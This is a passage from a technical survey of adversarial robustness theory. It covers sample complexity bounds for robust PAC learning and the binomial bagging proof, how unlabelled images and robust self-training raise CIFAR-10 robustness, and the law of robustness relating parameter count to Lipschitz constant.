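The example is contrived because, although its perturbation sets are ordinary distance balls, its classifiers err at single isolated points and each classifier needs its own error points. The number of error points that must fit into one perturbation set grows exponentially with $n$. If every perturbation set has at most $k$ members, requiring the learner to be proper increases the number of samples it needs by a limited amount, although a factor of order $\log k$ is sometimes unavoidable. For CIFAR-10 images with whole-number pixel values, each of the 3,072 numbers can take up to 17 values at the usual radius, so $\log_2 k$ is about 12,600.

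*Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) shows that a proper learner can succeed if both the class of classifiers and the class of their vulnerable regions have finite VC dimension. A classifier's vulnerable region is the set of inputs where some allowed perturbation changes its answer. In the contrived class, these regions have infinite VC dimension because the flaws can lie near any choice of inputs. The paper describes the condition as likely to hold for most natural classes and perturbation types. Proper learning also works for halfspaces under the usual norm-bounded perturbations, as the earlier bound of order $d/\alpha^2$ shows.

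### How a vote can be more robust than its members

Suppose an image with label $+1$ has three perturbed versions $z_1$, $z_2$ and $z_3$, and each of three classifiers errs on a different one:

| Perturbed image | First classifier | Second classifier | Third classifier | Majority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $z_1$ | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| $z_2$ | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| $z_3$ | +1 | +1 | −1 | +1 |

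The adversary can fool each of the three classifiers on this image, so each has a robust error of 100% on it, but their majority vote has a robust error of zero. This cannot happen in ordinary learning, where the vote is wrong whenever all three classifiers misclassify the image. To fool the vote, the adversary needs a single perturbation that fools at least half of the classifiers. If the second classifier also erred on $z_1$, the adversary could use $z_1$ to fool the vote.

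In the contrived class, no two classifiers share a flaw, so a vote among any three of them answers $+1$ everywhere.

Montasser and colleagues turned this into a learner for every class with finite $v$. Their algorithm runs RERM on every small subset of the training data, with about $v$ examples in each, and pools the resulting classifiers. It then assigns a weight to every perturbed version of the training examples. Whatever the weights, some classifier in the pool errs on less than a third of the total. The algorithm adds this classifier to a majority vote, raises the weight of the perturbations it gets wrong, and repeats. This procedure, known as boosting, ends with a vote that is correct on every perturbation of every training example. There may be infinitely many perturbations, so the algorithm groups those that each classifier in the pool labels the same way and uses only one from each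 group.

A random selection of about $v^*$ voters can then replace the full vote, because its vote shares are nearly the same on every input at once. Here $v^*$ is the *dual VC dimension*, which exchanges the roles of inputs and classifiers in the VC dimension. It is the largest number of classifiers whose answers can form every possible combination as the input varies. For halfspaces in the plane, two lines can cut it into four regions, one for each combination of two answers. Three lines produce at most seven regions, but three answers have eight combinations, so $v^* = 2$.

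The thinned vote has about $v^*$ voters, each trained on about $v$ examples, so it depends on only about $v \cdot v^*$ training examples. If a small part of the training data determines a classifier and that classifier is robust on the rest, it is unlikely to do badly on new data. In the realizable setting this gives a sample complexity of order $v v^*/\alpha$, up to logarithmic factors and the term for $\delta$.

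However, $v^*$ can be as large as $2^{v+1}-1$, which is 2,047 for $v = 10$. At $\alpha = 1\%$, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is then about two million examples for robust learning, compared with 1,000 for ordinary learning. For halfspaces $v^*$ is at most order $v$, and for networks of threshold units it is at most polynomial in $v$, so the bound is exponential in $v$ only for less familiar classes.

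Nobody knew whether any class needed this many examples. The lower bound Montasser and colleagues proved uses a quantity that never exceeds $v$. They also showed that $v$ can be far larger than the number of examples needed for a particular adversary. If the adversary may replace any input with any other, only the two constant classifiers are worth considering. One example is enough to choose between them, even if the class contains every possible function and $v$ is infinite.

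### The bounds of August and September 2026

In August 2026, Montasser proved that robust learning in the realizable setting needs only order

$$\frac{v + \log(1/\delta)}{\alpha}$$

examples, whatever the perturbation sets. Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved the same bound independently in September with a different argument. The dual VC dimension no longer appears, and the rate is that of ordinary learning. No general bound can improve on it by more than a constant factor, because an adversary who may change nothing is also covered, and robust learning is then ordinary learning. The result confirms a conjecture that Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro made in 2022.

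In the agnostic setting the two papers prove different things. Montasser combines the new learner with a reduction from the 2019 paper. It first finds the largest part of the training set that some classifier in the class fits robustly, then applies boosting to that part. The resulting bound on the excess robust error is of order $\sqrt{v\log^2 n/n}$, plus a term for $\delta$. Hanneke and Shaeiri remove the logarithms and obtain the optimal rate. If $R^*$ is the lowest robust error in the class, their learner's robust error is at most

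$$R^* + C\left(\sqrt{\frac{R^*\,(v+\log(1/\delta))}{n}} + \frac{v+\log(1/\delta)}{n}\right)$$

for some constant $C$. With $v = 10$, $n = 100{,}000$ and $R^* = 1\%$, leaving out constants and $\delta$, the excess is about 0.1% in this bound and about 12% in Montasser's.

Earlier work had come close to a linear bound on an easier task, in which the learner competed only with classifiers that are robust at a slightly larger radius. According to Montasser, the best such bound contained an extra factor that grows with the input dimension. This factor is about 7,000 for $d = 3072$ and a radius 10% larger, and the new bound removes it. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that some classes with $v = 1$ have no proper learner even with the larger radius.

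Both papers are recent preprints, and their proofs have had little time for outside scrutiny. Both disclose that language models helped with the mathematics. Hanneke and Shaeiri write that the main technical ideas emerged from their long exchange with two models, ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Pro and Fable 5. The realizable bound has two different proofs, one of them short enough to check by hand, which makes an error in that result less likely. Only Hanneke and Shaeiri's longer proof establishes the optimal agnostic rate.

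### The proof by binomial bagging

Bagging is an old method that trains the same learner on many random samples of the training set and combines the resulting classifiers by vote. Hanneke and Shaeiri use a version called *binomial bagging*, in which each of the $n$ training examples enters a subset independently with probability one half. RERM produces a classifier from each subset. In the idealised version, the vote includes the classifiers from all $2^n$ subsets.

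We can estimate the vote's robust error on new data by removing each training example in turn and letting the classifiers trained on subsets of the other $n-1$ vote on every perturbation of it. Let $q$ be the number of removed examples for which the vote is wrong on at least one perturbation. Hanneke and Shaeiri prove that in the realizable setting $q \le 60v$ for every training set, however large. Like a new example, a removed one is not used to train the classifiers that vote on it, so the expected robust error is at most about $60v/n$.

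For each of the $q$ failures, the proof fixes one perturbation $z_i$ on which the vote was wrong. It then counts, in two steps, how often the classifiers err on these $q$ points.

**Many subsets produce many errors.** Half of all subsets leave out example $i$. Their classifiers took part in the vote when example $i$ was removed, and that vote was wrong on $z_i$, so at least half of them err on $z_i$. So at least a quarter of all subsets produce a classifier that errs on $z_i$. This holds for each of the $q$ points, so a classifier errs on at least $q/4$ of them on average. No classifier can err on more than $q$, so at least one sixteenth of all subsets must produce classifiers with $q/5$ errors or more. Otherwise, the average would be below $q/4$.

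**No pattern of errors can occur too often.** An error pattern is the list of points among the $q$ that a classifier gets wrong. A class with VC dimension $v$ can produce only a limited number $M$ of patterns on these points. Sauer's lemma gives $M \le (eq/v)^v$ when $q \ge v$. Some pattern with at least $q/5$ errors must therefore come from at least $2^n/(16M)$ subsets.

But a classifier that errs on $z_i$ cannot have had example $i$ in its training subset. RERM returns a classifier that is correct on all perturbations of its training examples, and $z_i$ is one of the perturbations of example $i$. All subsets that produce this pattern must therefore leave out the same $q/5$ or more examples, and at most $2^{n-q/5}$ subsets do. Comparing the two counts gives

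$$2^{q/5} \le 16M \le 16\left(\frac{eq}{v}\right)^v.$$

The left side grows exponentially in $q$ and the right side only like a power of $q$, so $q$ can't be large. The inequality already fails at $q = 60v$.

When $v = 1$ and $q = 60$, the class can produce at most 61 patterns on the 60 points. At least 1/16 of the subsets produce 12 or more errors, so some pattern with that many errors comes from at least 1/976 of all subsets. These subsets all leave out the same 12 examples, but only 1/4,096 of all subsets do that, which is a contradiction.

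This argument doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation sets. The proof fixes the points $z_i$ before considering any single classifier, so it can treat them as ordinary inputs. This doesn't work for a single RERM classifier, because the adversary chooses the perturbation after seeing the classifier and can choose a different one for each classifier. In the contrived class, this freedom lets the adversary defeat every proper learner.

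The bound above holds on average over training sets. To make it hold with probability $1-\delta$, Hanneke and Shaeiri build such a vote from the first $t$ examples for every $t$ from about $n/4$ to $n-1$, then take a majority among these votes. If the majority fails on some perturbation, at least half of the votes fail on it, so the majority's robust error is at most twice their average. The higher confidence adds little to the bound, since lowering $\delta$ from 5% to 0.1% has the same effect as raising $v$ by about 4, up to constants.

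Montasser also uses bagging, but draws each sample with replacement from an initial part of the data. The proof relies on a known theorem for ordinary learning that limits how often classifiers trained on different samples err on the same input. If every possible input is replaced with one of its perturbations, chosen before any training, the result is an ordinary learning problem. The classifiers from RERM still fit its training data, so the theorem applies. Since the theorem applies to every such choice, it also applies when each input's chosen perturbation is the one that fools the largest share of the classifiers.

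In the agnostic setting, RERM may have to misclassify some of its own training examples, so an error on $z_i$ no longer shows that the subset left out example $i$. Hanneke and Shaeiri instead compare how often the classifiers err on examples inside and outside their training subsets. They also replace the fixed majority rule with a cut-off on the share of classifiers that choose a given label, which their learner picks using held-out data.

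The same counting argument gives a new condition for proper learning. Suppose there is a number $k$ such that, for any finite collection of classifiers from the class, some classifier in the class matches the collection's majority label wherever fewer than one in $k$ of them output the other label. Hanneke and Shaeiri show that a proper robust learner then needs at most order $(k\,v\log k + \log(1/\delta))/\alpha$ examples. The contrived class has no such $k$. In a large collection of its classifiers, at most one outputs $-1$ at any given point, so the matching classifier would have to output $+1$ everywhere, and the class contains no such classifier.

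### How many times the learner must solve RERM

A vote over $2^n$ subsets is too large to compute. As in the 2019 algorithm, a random selection of about $v^*$ voters approximates the full vote, so the dual VC dimension $v^*$ now affects the running time instead of the number of examples. Montasser's algorithm needs order $v^* + \log(1/\delta)$ calls to RERM, while the 2019 algorithm needed order $n^v$. For $n = 50{,}000$ and $v = 10$, that is a few thousand calls at most, compared with about $10^{47}$, up to constants. The new calls are independent and can run in parallel, whereas boosting must run in sequence because each round depends on the errors of the previous ones.

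For some classes, about $v^*$ calls are also necessary. Montasser constructs classes with $v^* = 2^{v+1}-1$ on which any learner that makes at most $v^*-1$ calls can have robust error above 1/5 with probability at least 1/3, even with arbitrarily many examples. So 2,046 calls may not be enough when $v = 10$.

The smallest case has $v = 1$ and $v^* = 3$. Suppose that a learner has made two calls and received two classifiers. The class is so large that many of its members fit the training data, so the perfectly robust one is probably not among the two. The construction then guarantees two inputs A and B like these:

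| Input | Correct label | First returned classifier | Second returned classifier | Any other classifier in the class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

The two returned classifiers give the same answers on A as on B, so no rule for combining them can distinguish the inputs. The learner might still try to recognise A and B directly, so the construction contains many scrambled copies of the inputs, and new examples mostly come from copies that were absent from the training data. With a third classifier, a majority vote would be right on both inputs. For larger $v$, the construction splits up to $v^*-1$ returned classifiers into two halves and finds a pair of inputs in the same way.

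Ordinary learning has no such requirement. Montasser cites recent work showing that a vote among three classifiers, each with no errors on its training sample, reaches the optimal rate for any class. The lower bound for robust learning applies only to learners that access the class solely through calls to RERM. A learner that uses the structure of a class can often do better, and for halfspaces one call is enough.

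Making few calls does not help if even one call is infeasible, and for quadratic classifiers in the maximum norm, one call is infeasible unless NP = RP. In the cryptographic tasks, a 500-bit key gives a class with a VC dimension of at most 500, so the difficulty is entirely computational.

### Why the Gaussian gap remains

Schmidt and colleagues proved that robust learning needs far more examples than ordinary learning for one type of distribution, with two Gaussian classes. The theorems of 2026 do not contradict this result, because they concern the number of examples that is enough for every distribution.

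The classifiers in the Gaussian task are halfspaces through the origin, with $v = d$. For CIFAR-10's dimension and a target error of 1%, the numbers compare as follows (constants left out of the first row):

| Data, with $d = 3072$ | Ordinary learning | Robust learning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardest distribution for halfspaces, realizable | order 300,000 | order 300,000 |
| Gaussian task with $\sigma = 3.7$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | 1 | about 7 |

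On the hardest distributions, a learner without an adversary already needs order $d/\alpha$ examples, and the adversary can add at most a constant factor. The Gaussian task is so easy without an adversary that its cost stays far below $d/\alpha$ even after rising to about $\sqrt d$. (Gaussian classes overlap slightly, so the task is agnostic. But the best robust error here is so small that Hanneke and Shaeiri's agnostic bound also gives order $d/\alpha$.)

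The new bound therefore limits the size of such gaps. In the realizable setting, an adversary can raise the number of samples needed on an easy distribution to at most order $v/\alpha$. The earlier lower bound of order $d/\alpha$ for linearly separated data shows that the number can rise that far. If ordinary learners need few samples on photographs because of a property that small perturbations destroy, photographs could also have a large gap.

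### What the bounds say about neural networks

A bound in terms of $v$ gives little guarantee for large networks. Such networks can fit the CIFAR-10 training images even when the labels are random, which suggests a VC dimension of at least 50,000. With $v = n = 50{,}000$, the bound $60v/n$ on the robust error is 6,000%, which is uninformative because error cannot exceed 100%. Lowering the bound to 1% with the same $v$ would require 300 million training images. A smaller constant than 60 would reduce this number, but the bound would still be above 100% for networks whose VC dimension is far larger than the number of images.

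The corresponding bound for ordinary learning is just as uninformative, yet ordinarily trained networks classify new photographs well. Their success must depend on the data or the training procedure, neither of which $v$ reflects. Equal worst-case bounds therefore don't imply that networks need similar numbers of images for robust and ordinary training. The theorems also assume two labels and an exact solution of RERM, whereas adversarial training on CIFAR-10 uses ten labels and solves RERM only approximately.

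The proofs suggest adversarially training networks on different halves of the data and having them vote. If the networks fail on different perturbations, the vote would be more robust than any one of them. Hanneke and Shaeiri leave open whether such voting would improve robust generalization or reduce robust overfitting. On CIFAR-10, each network would see only about 25,000 of the 50,000 images. Adversarial examples made for one network also often fool another, so the errors may overlap too much for the vote to help.

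## 2019: unlabelled images reduce the shortage of data

The sample counts so far are for labelled examples. Labelling is often the expensive part of collecting data, because a program can download millions of photographs but people have to sort them into classes. In May and June 2019, four groups independently studied whether unlabelled examples could supply the extra data that robust learning needs.

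### Stability without labels

If a classifier gets a perturbed image wrong, either it already gets the original wrong or the perturbation changes its answer. The robust error of a classifier $f$ is therefore at most

$$\Pr\left[f(x)\neq y\right] + \Pr\left[\exists\, x' \in B(x) : f(x') \neq f(x)\right].$$

The second term measures how unstable the classifier is. It does not contain the label $y$, so one can estimate it by attacking unlabelled images and checking whether the classifier's answers change. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, prove a bound of this form in which labelled examples are needed only for the first term, as in ordinary learning.

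Most of the robust error of adversarially trained networks comes from the second term. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a CIFAR-10 network that misclassifies 13% of images without an attack and another 41% under attack.

A classifier that always answers "ship" is perfectly stable but useless, so training still requires some labels to match the classifier's answers to the correct classes.

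### Self-training in the Gaussian task

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, use unlabelled images through a method they call *robust self-training*:

1. Train an ordinary classifier on the labelled images.
2. Let this classifier label the unlabelled images. These assigned labels are called *pseudo-labels*.
3. Train a new classifier robustly on all the images, with the real labels where they exist and the pseudo-labels elsewhere.

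The first classifier only labels unperturbed images, so it doesn't have to be robust. Ordinary training is the better choice because it gives higher accuracy on these images.

Carmon and colleagues analyse this method in the Gaussian task of Schmidt and colleagues. They set the noise to $\sigma = (n_0 d)^{1/4}$, so that $n_0$ labelled examples are enough for an ordinary error of at most one third. The learner averages the labelled examples as before to get a first classifier, uses it to label $u$ new inputs, and then averages those. If $\varepsilon$ is below ½ and $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}$ is large enough, the expected robust error is at most 0.1% as soon as

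$$u \ge 288\,\varepsilon^2\sqrt{n_0 d}.$$

With labelled examples only, the same bound holds with 4 in place of 288. Self-training therefore needs a constant factor more inputs, but only $n_0$ of them need labels, so the extra data that robustness requires in this task can all be unlabelled. The total number of inputs still can't fall much below $\varepsilon^2\sqrt{n_0 d}$, because the lower bound of Schmidt and colleagues holds even if every input has a label.

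An input with the right pseudo-label adds $\theta$ to the average and an input with the wrong one subtracts it, so if a share $e$ of the pseudo-labels is wrong, the signal shrinks to $(1-2e)\,\theta$. The noise stays about the same, so the learner needs about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many inputs to compensate. That is 1.2 times as many if 5% of the labels are wrong, 9 times if a third are wrong and 100 times if 45% are wrong. The proof allows for five wrong labels in twelve, which multiplies the number of inputs by 36 and explains most of the difference between 4 and 288.

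In the earlier example with $d = 3072$, $\sigma = 3.7$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$, a classifier trained on one labelled example gets almost all pseudo-labels right, so seven unlabelled inputs are as good as seven labelled ones. If the noise doubles to $\sigma = 7.4$, the classifier typically mislabels 16% of the inputs. Reaching a robust error of 1% then requires about 60 labelled examples, or one labelled example and about 130 unlabelled ones.

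Uesato and colleagues also prove that one labelled example and on the order of $\varepsilon^2\sqrt d$ unlabelled ones bring the robust error to 1% under the original noise limit of Schmidt and colleagues. Zhai and colleagues' learner finds the direction in which the unlabelled inputs vary most, which is close to the line through the two class means, without using pseudo-labels. It then uses a single labelled example to determine which end is $+1$. Their theorem requires on the order of $d$ unlabelled inputs, many more than self-training needs.

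In *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data*, Najafi, Maeda and colleagues (2019) consider an adversary who can shift the whole data distribution by a limited amount. Their learner gives each unlabelled input a soft label, such as 70% cat and 30% dog, to avoid committing too early to a wrong answer. They bound the true adversarial risk when the labelled share of the data exceeds a minimum that depends on the distribution and the class of classifiers. Accepting a weaker bound lowers this minimum.

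Carmon and colleagues leave open whether unlabelled data can close every gap in sample complexity between ordinary and robust learning. Unlabelled data does not help when the obstacle is computation. In the tasks of Bubeck and colleagues, the label can be read from one extra number, so an ordinary classifier could correctly label any number of new inputs, but finding the hidden pattern would still be infeasible.

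### Extra photographs for CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 is a hand-picked part of 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures gathered from search engines. The rest of the collection is therefore a natural source of similar images, although most of it shows other things. Carmon and colleagues trained a network to recognise the ten classes plus an eleventh class for everything else. After removing everything close to a CIFAR-10 test image, they took the 50,000 images per class that the network classified with the highest confidence. Many of the resulting 500,000 images were still mislabelled, including many labelled as frogs or deer that showed neither animal.

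An ordinary network with 96.0% test accuracy supplied the pseudo-labels. For the robust training, Carmon and colleagues used the loss from TRADES, which adds to the ordinary loss a penalty on how much a perturbation can change the predicted probabilities. Uesato and colleagues also drew on Tiny Images, but filtered by search term as well as by a network's confidence. The table gives both groups' results at $\varepsilon = 8/255$:

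| Training | Extra images | Attack | Robust accuracy | Ordinary accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TRADES | none | tuned gradient attack | 55.4% | 84.9% |
| Carmon and colleagues | 500,000 | tuned gradient attack | 62.5% | 89.7% |
| Ordinary self-training | 500,000 | tuned gradient attack | 0% | 96.4% |
| TRADES | none | MultiTargeted | 52.6% | 84.9% |
| Uesato and colleagues, 34 layers | 200,000 | MultiTargeted | 53.4% | 85.9% |
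| Uesato and colleagues, 34 layers | 500,000 | MultiTargeted | 49.0% | 78.3% |
| Uesato and colleagues, 106 layers | 200,000 | MultiTargeted | 56.3% | 86.5% |

In Carmon and colleagues' experiment, the extra images raised robust accuracy by about 7 points over TRADES. The same architecture without the extra images reached only 54.1%, even with early stopping, so the network does not explain the gain. The same images raised the accuracy of ordinary training by only 0.4 points, from 96.0% to 96.4%. This fits the idea that 50,000 images are nearly enough for ordinary accuracy but too few for robust accuracy. Ordinary self-training gave no robustness, so the images improve robustness only when combined with robust training.

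The size of the gain depends on the attack used to measure it. The tuned gradient attack takes 40 steps from each of five random starting points. MultiTargeted is considerably stronger and runs a separate attack towards each wrong class, with 200 steps and 20 starting points per class. With 200,000 extra images, the 34-layer network of Uesato and colleagues beat TRADES by 5.1 points under a 20-step gradient attack, but by only 0.8 points under MultiTargeted. Most of their final improvement of 3.7 points came from making the network deeper. With so much data, the smaller networks had low robust accuracy even on the training images.

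The best network of Uesato and colleagues scored 61.1% under an ordinary gradient attack with 200 steps and 20 starting points, but 56.3% under MultiTargeted. The 62.5% that Carmon and colleagues reported is therefore probably several points too high.

Carmon and colleagues also tested the benefit of unlabelled images with *randomized smoothing*, which classifies many copies of an image with random noise added and returns the most common answer. A theorem guarantees that no perturbation below a certain size can change this answer. At $\varepsilon = 2/255$, a quarter of the usual radius, the guaranteed accuracy rose from 58.6% to 63.8% with the 500,000 images. This gain cannot be an artefact of a weak attack, because the guarantee doesn't depend on any attack.

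### The same images with and without labels

Tiny Images has no reliable labels, so these experiments cannot tell how much better the extra images would have been with correct ones. Both groups tested this by hiding labels that they had:

| Dataset and $\varepsilon$ | Labelled images | Further images | Robust accuracy without the further images | With them, labels hidden | With them, labels given |
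| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 (Uesato and colleagues) | 4,000 | 32,000 | 32.5% | 54.1% | 55.5% |
| SVHN, 0.01 (Uesato and colleagues) | 1,000 | 60,000 | 66.0% | 84.4% | 86.2% |
| SVHN, 4/255 (Carmon and colleagues) | 73,000 | 531,000 | 75.3% | 86.0% | 86.4% |

In each case, adding the images without labels gave more than 90% of the gain from adding them with labels. The last row is the easiest test because only 1.6% of the pseudo-labels for the extra SVHN images were wrong.

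Uesato and colleagues also made the pseudo-labels worse on purpose. They trained the first classifier on fewer and fewer CIFAR-10 images, until it mislabelled 48% of the rest. Robust accuracy hardly changed as the share of wrong labels rose from 7% to 23%, and even at 48% it was 6.3 points above that of the methods without extra images. In ordinary training with such labels, accuracy fell by nearly 0.8 points for every additional point of wrong labels. (With ten classes, 48% wrong labels are still far from worthless, because random guessing would get 90% wrong.)

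Uesato and colleagues believe that the unlabelled images mainly improve the stability of predictions, which depends little on whether the labels are right. Stability can't be the whole explanation, because when Carmon and colleagues dropped the pseudo-labels and only penalised unstable predictions on the 500,000 images, robust accuracy was 56.5% instead of 62.5%. They suspect that fixed pseudo-labels help because they are mostly right and so give the network a direct signal.

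Useful pseudo-labels require few real labels. With labels for 8,000 of the CIFAR-10 images, Carmon and colleagues matched the best robust accuracy of methods that used all 50,000 labels and no extra images. With 2,000 labels, their accuracy was 2 percentage points lower. These results somewhat understate the number of labels needed, because the network that selected the extra images was trained on all the labels.

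### Which images help

The extra images have to come from nearly the same distribution as the original ones. In the Gaussian task, an irrelevant input adds only noise to the average. If half of the unlabelled inputs are irrelevant, self-training needs four times as many inputs in total, including twice as many relevant ones. Carmon and colleagues prove that this increase is unavoidable for their method, up to a constant factor.

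They also mixed their 500,000 images with random ones from Tiny Images. Adversarial training gained almost nothing from random images alone, gained noticeably when half the images were relevant, and did about as well with 80% relevant images as with only relevant ones. The method with guarantees was more sensitive to irrelevant images. When 20% or fewer were relevant, its accuracy dropped below that of training without extra images.

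Uesato and colleagues trained with 4,000 labelled images and reached a robust accuracy of 54.1% by adding 32,000 unlabelled images from CIFAR-10 itself, compared with 48.6% by adding 32,000 from Tiny Images. Their network also got worse when they increased the number of Tiny Images pictures from 200,000 to 500,000, which they attribute to a larger share of unsuitable pictures. Carmon and colleagues did benefit from 500,000 images, but they selected them differently.

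A network's confidence is an imperfect filter for unlabelled images. *C-Score* (2026), which is about ordinary learning, warns that confidence can become an unreliable guide to label quality when the unlabelled data come from a different distribution. Near-copies of test images in the unlabelled data can also inflate measured robust accuracy. It was 0.5 to 2 points higher in a first version of Uesato and colleagues' experiments, in which they had removed only exact copies.

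Even with the extra images, robust accuracy stayed 27 points below ordinary accuracy for the network of Carmon and colleagues and 30 points below for the best one of Uesato and colleagues. Carmon and colleagues also found that Tiny Images contains few relevant images beyond the 500,000 they used. In their tests, 100,000 images gave about half the gain of 500,000, so raising robust accuracy another 7 points might have required a very large number of further images. They could not establish the trend, however, because they had not tuned the training separately for each amount of data.

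## 2020–2021: the law of robustness and the number of parameters it demands

Most of Uesato and colleagues' final gain came from using a deeper network. An earlier experiment on MNIST had shown the effect of network size more clearly. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) adversarially trained a small convolutional network at $\varepsilon = 0.3$ in the maximum norm and kept doubling its width. Wider versions became robust, but the smallest gave every image the same label, even though they could classify accurately after ordinary training.

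Neither experiment shows how large a robust network has to be. In 2020 and 2021, theorists proposed an answer and proved much of it. For a certain notion of robustness, a network needs about as many parameters as the number of training examples multiplied by the dimension of the data.

### A conjecture for networks with one hidden layer

Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj (2020), in *A law of robustness for two-layers neural networks*, measured robustness by the network's Lipschitz constant, or steepest slope, in Euclidean distance. They considered networks of the form

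$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\psi(w_j\cdot x + b_j),$$

with $m$ neurons and a fixed function $\psi$, such as the rectified linear unit $\text{ReLU}(t) = \max(t, 0)$. The training data are $n$ random points on the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions, and a coin toss labels each of them $+1$ or $-1$. These labels follow no rule, so the network can only memorise them. The conjecture is that, with high probability, every network that fits all the labels has

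$$\text{Lip}(f) \ge C\sqrt{\frac{n}{m}}$$

for some constant $C > 0$.

Researchers already knew that on the order of $n/d$ neurons are enough to memorise such data. With so few neurons, the conjecture implies a slope of at least order $\sqrt d$. Keeping the slope from growing with the dimension would take on the order of $n$ neurons, or one per training point. For $n = 50{,}000$ and $d = 3072$, as in CIFAR-10, the smallest network that fits the data would have about 16 neurons and a slope of about 55, ignoring constants. Its output could fall from $+1$ to 0 within a distance of 1/55 in some places, while two random points on the sphere are typically 1.4 apart.

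A much smoother function can fit the data. With high probability all the points are at least 1 apart, so some function whose slope never exceeds a small constant passes through all the labels. The conjecture is therefore only about what a network of a given size can represent.

One neuron per point is enough for a smooth fit. Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj give the $i$-th neuron the output

$$10\,y_i\,\text{ReLU}(x_i\cdot x - 0.9),$$

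which equals $y_i$ at the training point $x_i$ and is zero outside a small cap around it. The caps don't overlap, so the sum fits every label with a slope of 10. With fewer neurons, each neuron can serve a group of $n/m$ points with the same label. The slope of this construction grows like $n/m$, up to a logarithm, which is faster than the $\sqrt{n/m}$ that they believe is achievable.

They proved the lower bound for any $\psi$ when $n$ is about as large as $d$, and for polynomial $\psi$ when the network is about as small as it can be. They also trained ReLU networks on random labels and recorded the largest gradient norm among 1,000 random inputs. With $n = 10{,}000$ and $d$ between 10 and 5,000, this norm stayed roughly constant for $m = n$ and grew in proportion to $\sqrt d$ for $m = 10n/d$. The experiment agrees with the conjecture but can't confirm it, because training might have missed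 a smoother network of the same size.

*A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks* (2021) proved the conjecture for networks with bounded weights. *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (Shmalo, 2026) proved it for weights of any size, up to a logarithmic factor, when $\psi$ is piecewise linear, like ReLU.

### The universal law and its assumptions

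A neuron that reads $d$ numbers has about $d$ parameters, so a network with $m$ neurons has about $p = md$ parameters, and $\sqrt{n/m}$ is the same as $\sqrt{nd/p}$. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved a lower bound of this second form for almost any kind of model, including deep networks. They call it the universal law of robustness. It has four main assumptions:

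- **Inputs.** The input distribution satisfies *isoperimetry* with a constant $c$. This means that for every bounded function $f$ with Lipschitz constant $L$ and every $t \ge 0$,

$$\Pr\left[\,|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f| \ge t\,\right] \le 2\,e^{-d t^2/(2cL^2)}.$$

- **Labels.** The labels are numbers between $-1$ and $1$ that the input does not fully determine. The noise level $\sigma^2$ is the average variance of the label once the input is known, and it must be positive.
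- **Parameters.** The $p$ parameters lie in a set of diameter $W$, and moving them by a distance $s$ changes the output by at most $Js$ at every input.
- **Fit.** The mean squared error on the training data is at most $\sigma^2 - \gamma$ for some $\gamma > 0$, so the model fits the data better than the noise level.

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every model in the class that fits this well then has

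$$\text{Lip}(f) \ge \frac{C\gamma}{\sigma\sqrt c}\,\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p\,\log(1+60WJ/\gamma) + \log(4/\delta)}}.$$

This is of order $\sqrt{nd/p}$, up to logarithms, when the noise level and $\gamma$ are fixed. The dimension must also exceed a constant times $cL^2\sigma^2/\gamma^2$, where $L$ is the slope; otherwise, a slightly weaker bound holds. If we ignore the constants, a model with 50,000 parameters would have a slope of at least 55 on a dataset the size of CIFAR-10. A hundred times as many parameters would lower this bound to 5.5, and lowering it to 1 would take about 154 million parameters.

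Isoperimetry is a form of the concentration of measure that the impossibility theorems of 2018 relied on. It holds for Gaussian data and for data spread evenly over a sphere or a cube, all scaled to a size of about 1. Bubeck and Sellke also allow the data to be a mixture of several distributions that are far apart, for instance one for each kind of object, as long as each satisfies isoperimetry and their number is small compared with $n\gamma^2$. Such a mixture can have a robust classifier, so the law could apply to photographs even though measurements on CIFAR-10 had found too little concentration to rule one out.

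For labels of $\pm1$, $\sigma^2 = 1$ if a coin toss decides every label, and $\sigma^2 = 0.19$ if a random 5% of the labels are wrong. In the second case, the best possible predictor, which uses the true rule and the error rate, has a mean squared error of 0.19. The law applies to models whose training error is below this value. Without noise, no such bound could hold in general, because a small, smooth model might match the true rule perfectly.

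The law therefore doesn't apply to a model whose training stops once its error has fallen to the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke note this exception and regard the early-stopping experiments of Rice and colleagues as confirming it. Those experiments fit the theory, but wider networks did better in them even with early stopping. The law doesn't explain why size would help a network that has not fitted the noise, so some of the benefit of size must have another cause.

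The limit on the size of the parameters is necessary because a single number with enough digits can store any amount of information. Bubeck and Sellke construct a three-layer network with one adjustable parameter that fits three quarters of the random labels on as many as $2^d/100$ points. Its slope is only of order $d^{3/2}$, far below what the formula would give for $p = 1$. But the parameter may have to be as large as $2^{2^d}$, which has 309 digits for $d = 10$. The network also uses an artificial $\psi$ with no known explicit formula.

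For ordinary deep networks with weights of moderate size, the logarithm in the formula grows in proportion to the number of layers $D$, so the bound becomes $\sqrt{nd/(Dp)}$. Taken literally, this would favour deep networks over wide ones. But the dependence on depth nearly disappears if the product of the layers' norms stays moderate. This product is an upper limit on the network's slope, and many training methods already control it.

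### Why a small, smooth model cannot fit noise

The proof is easiest to follow for coin-toss labels and a perfect fit. It has three steps.

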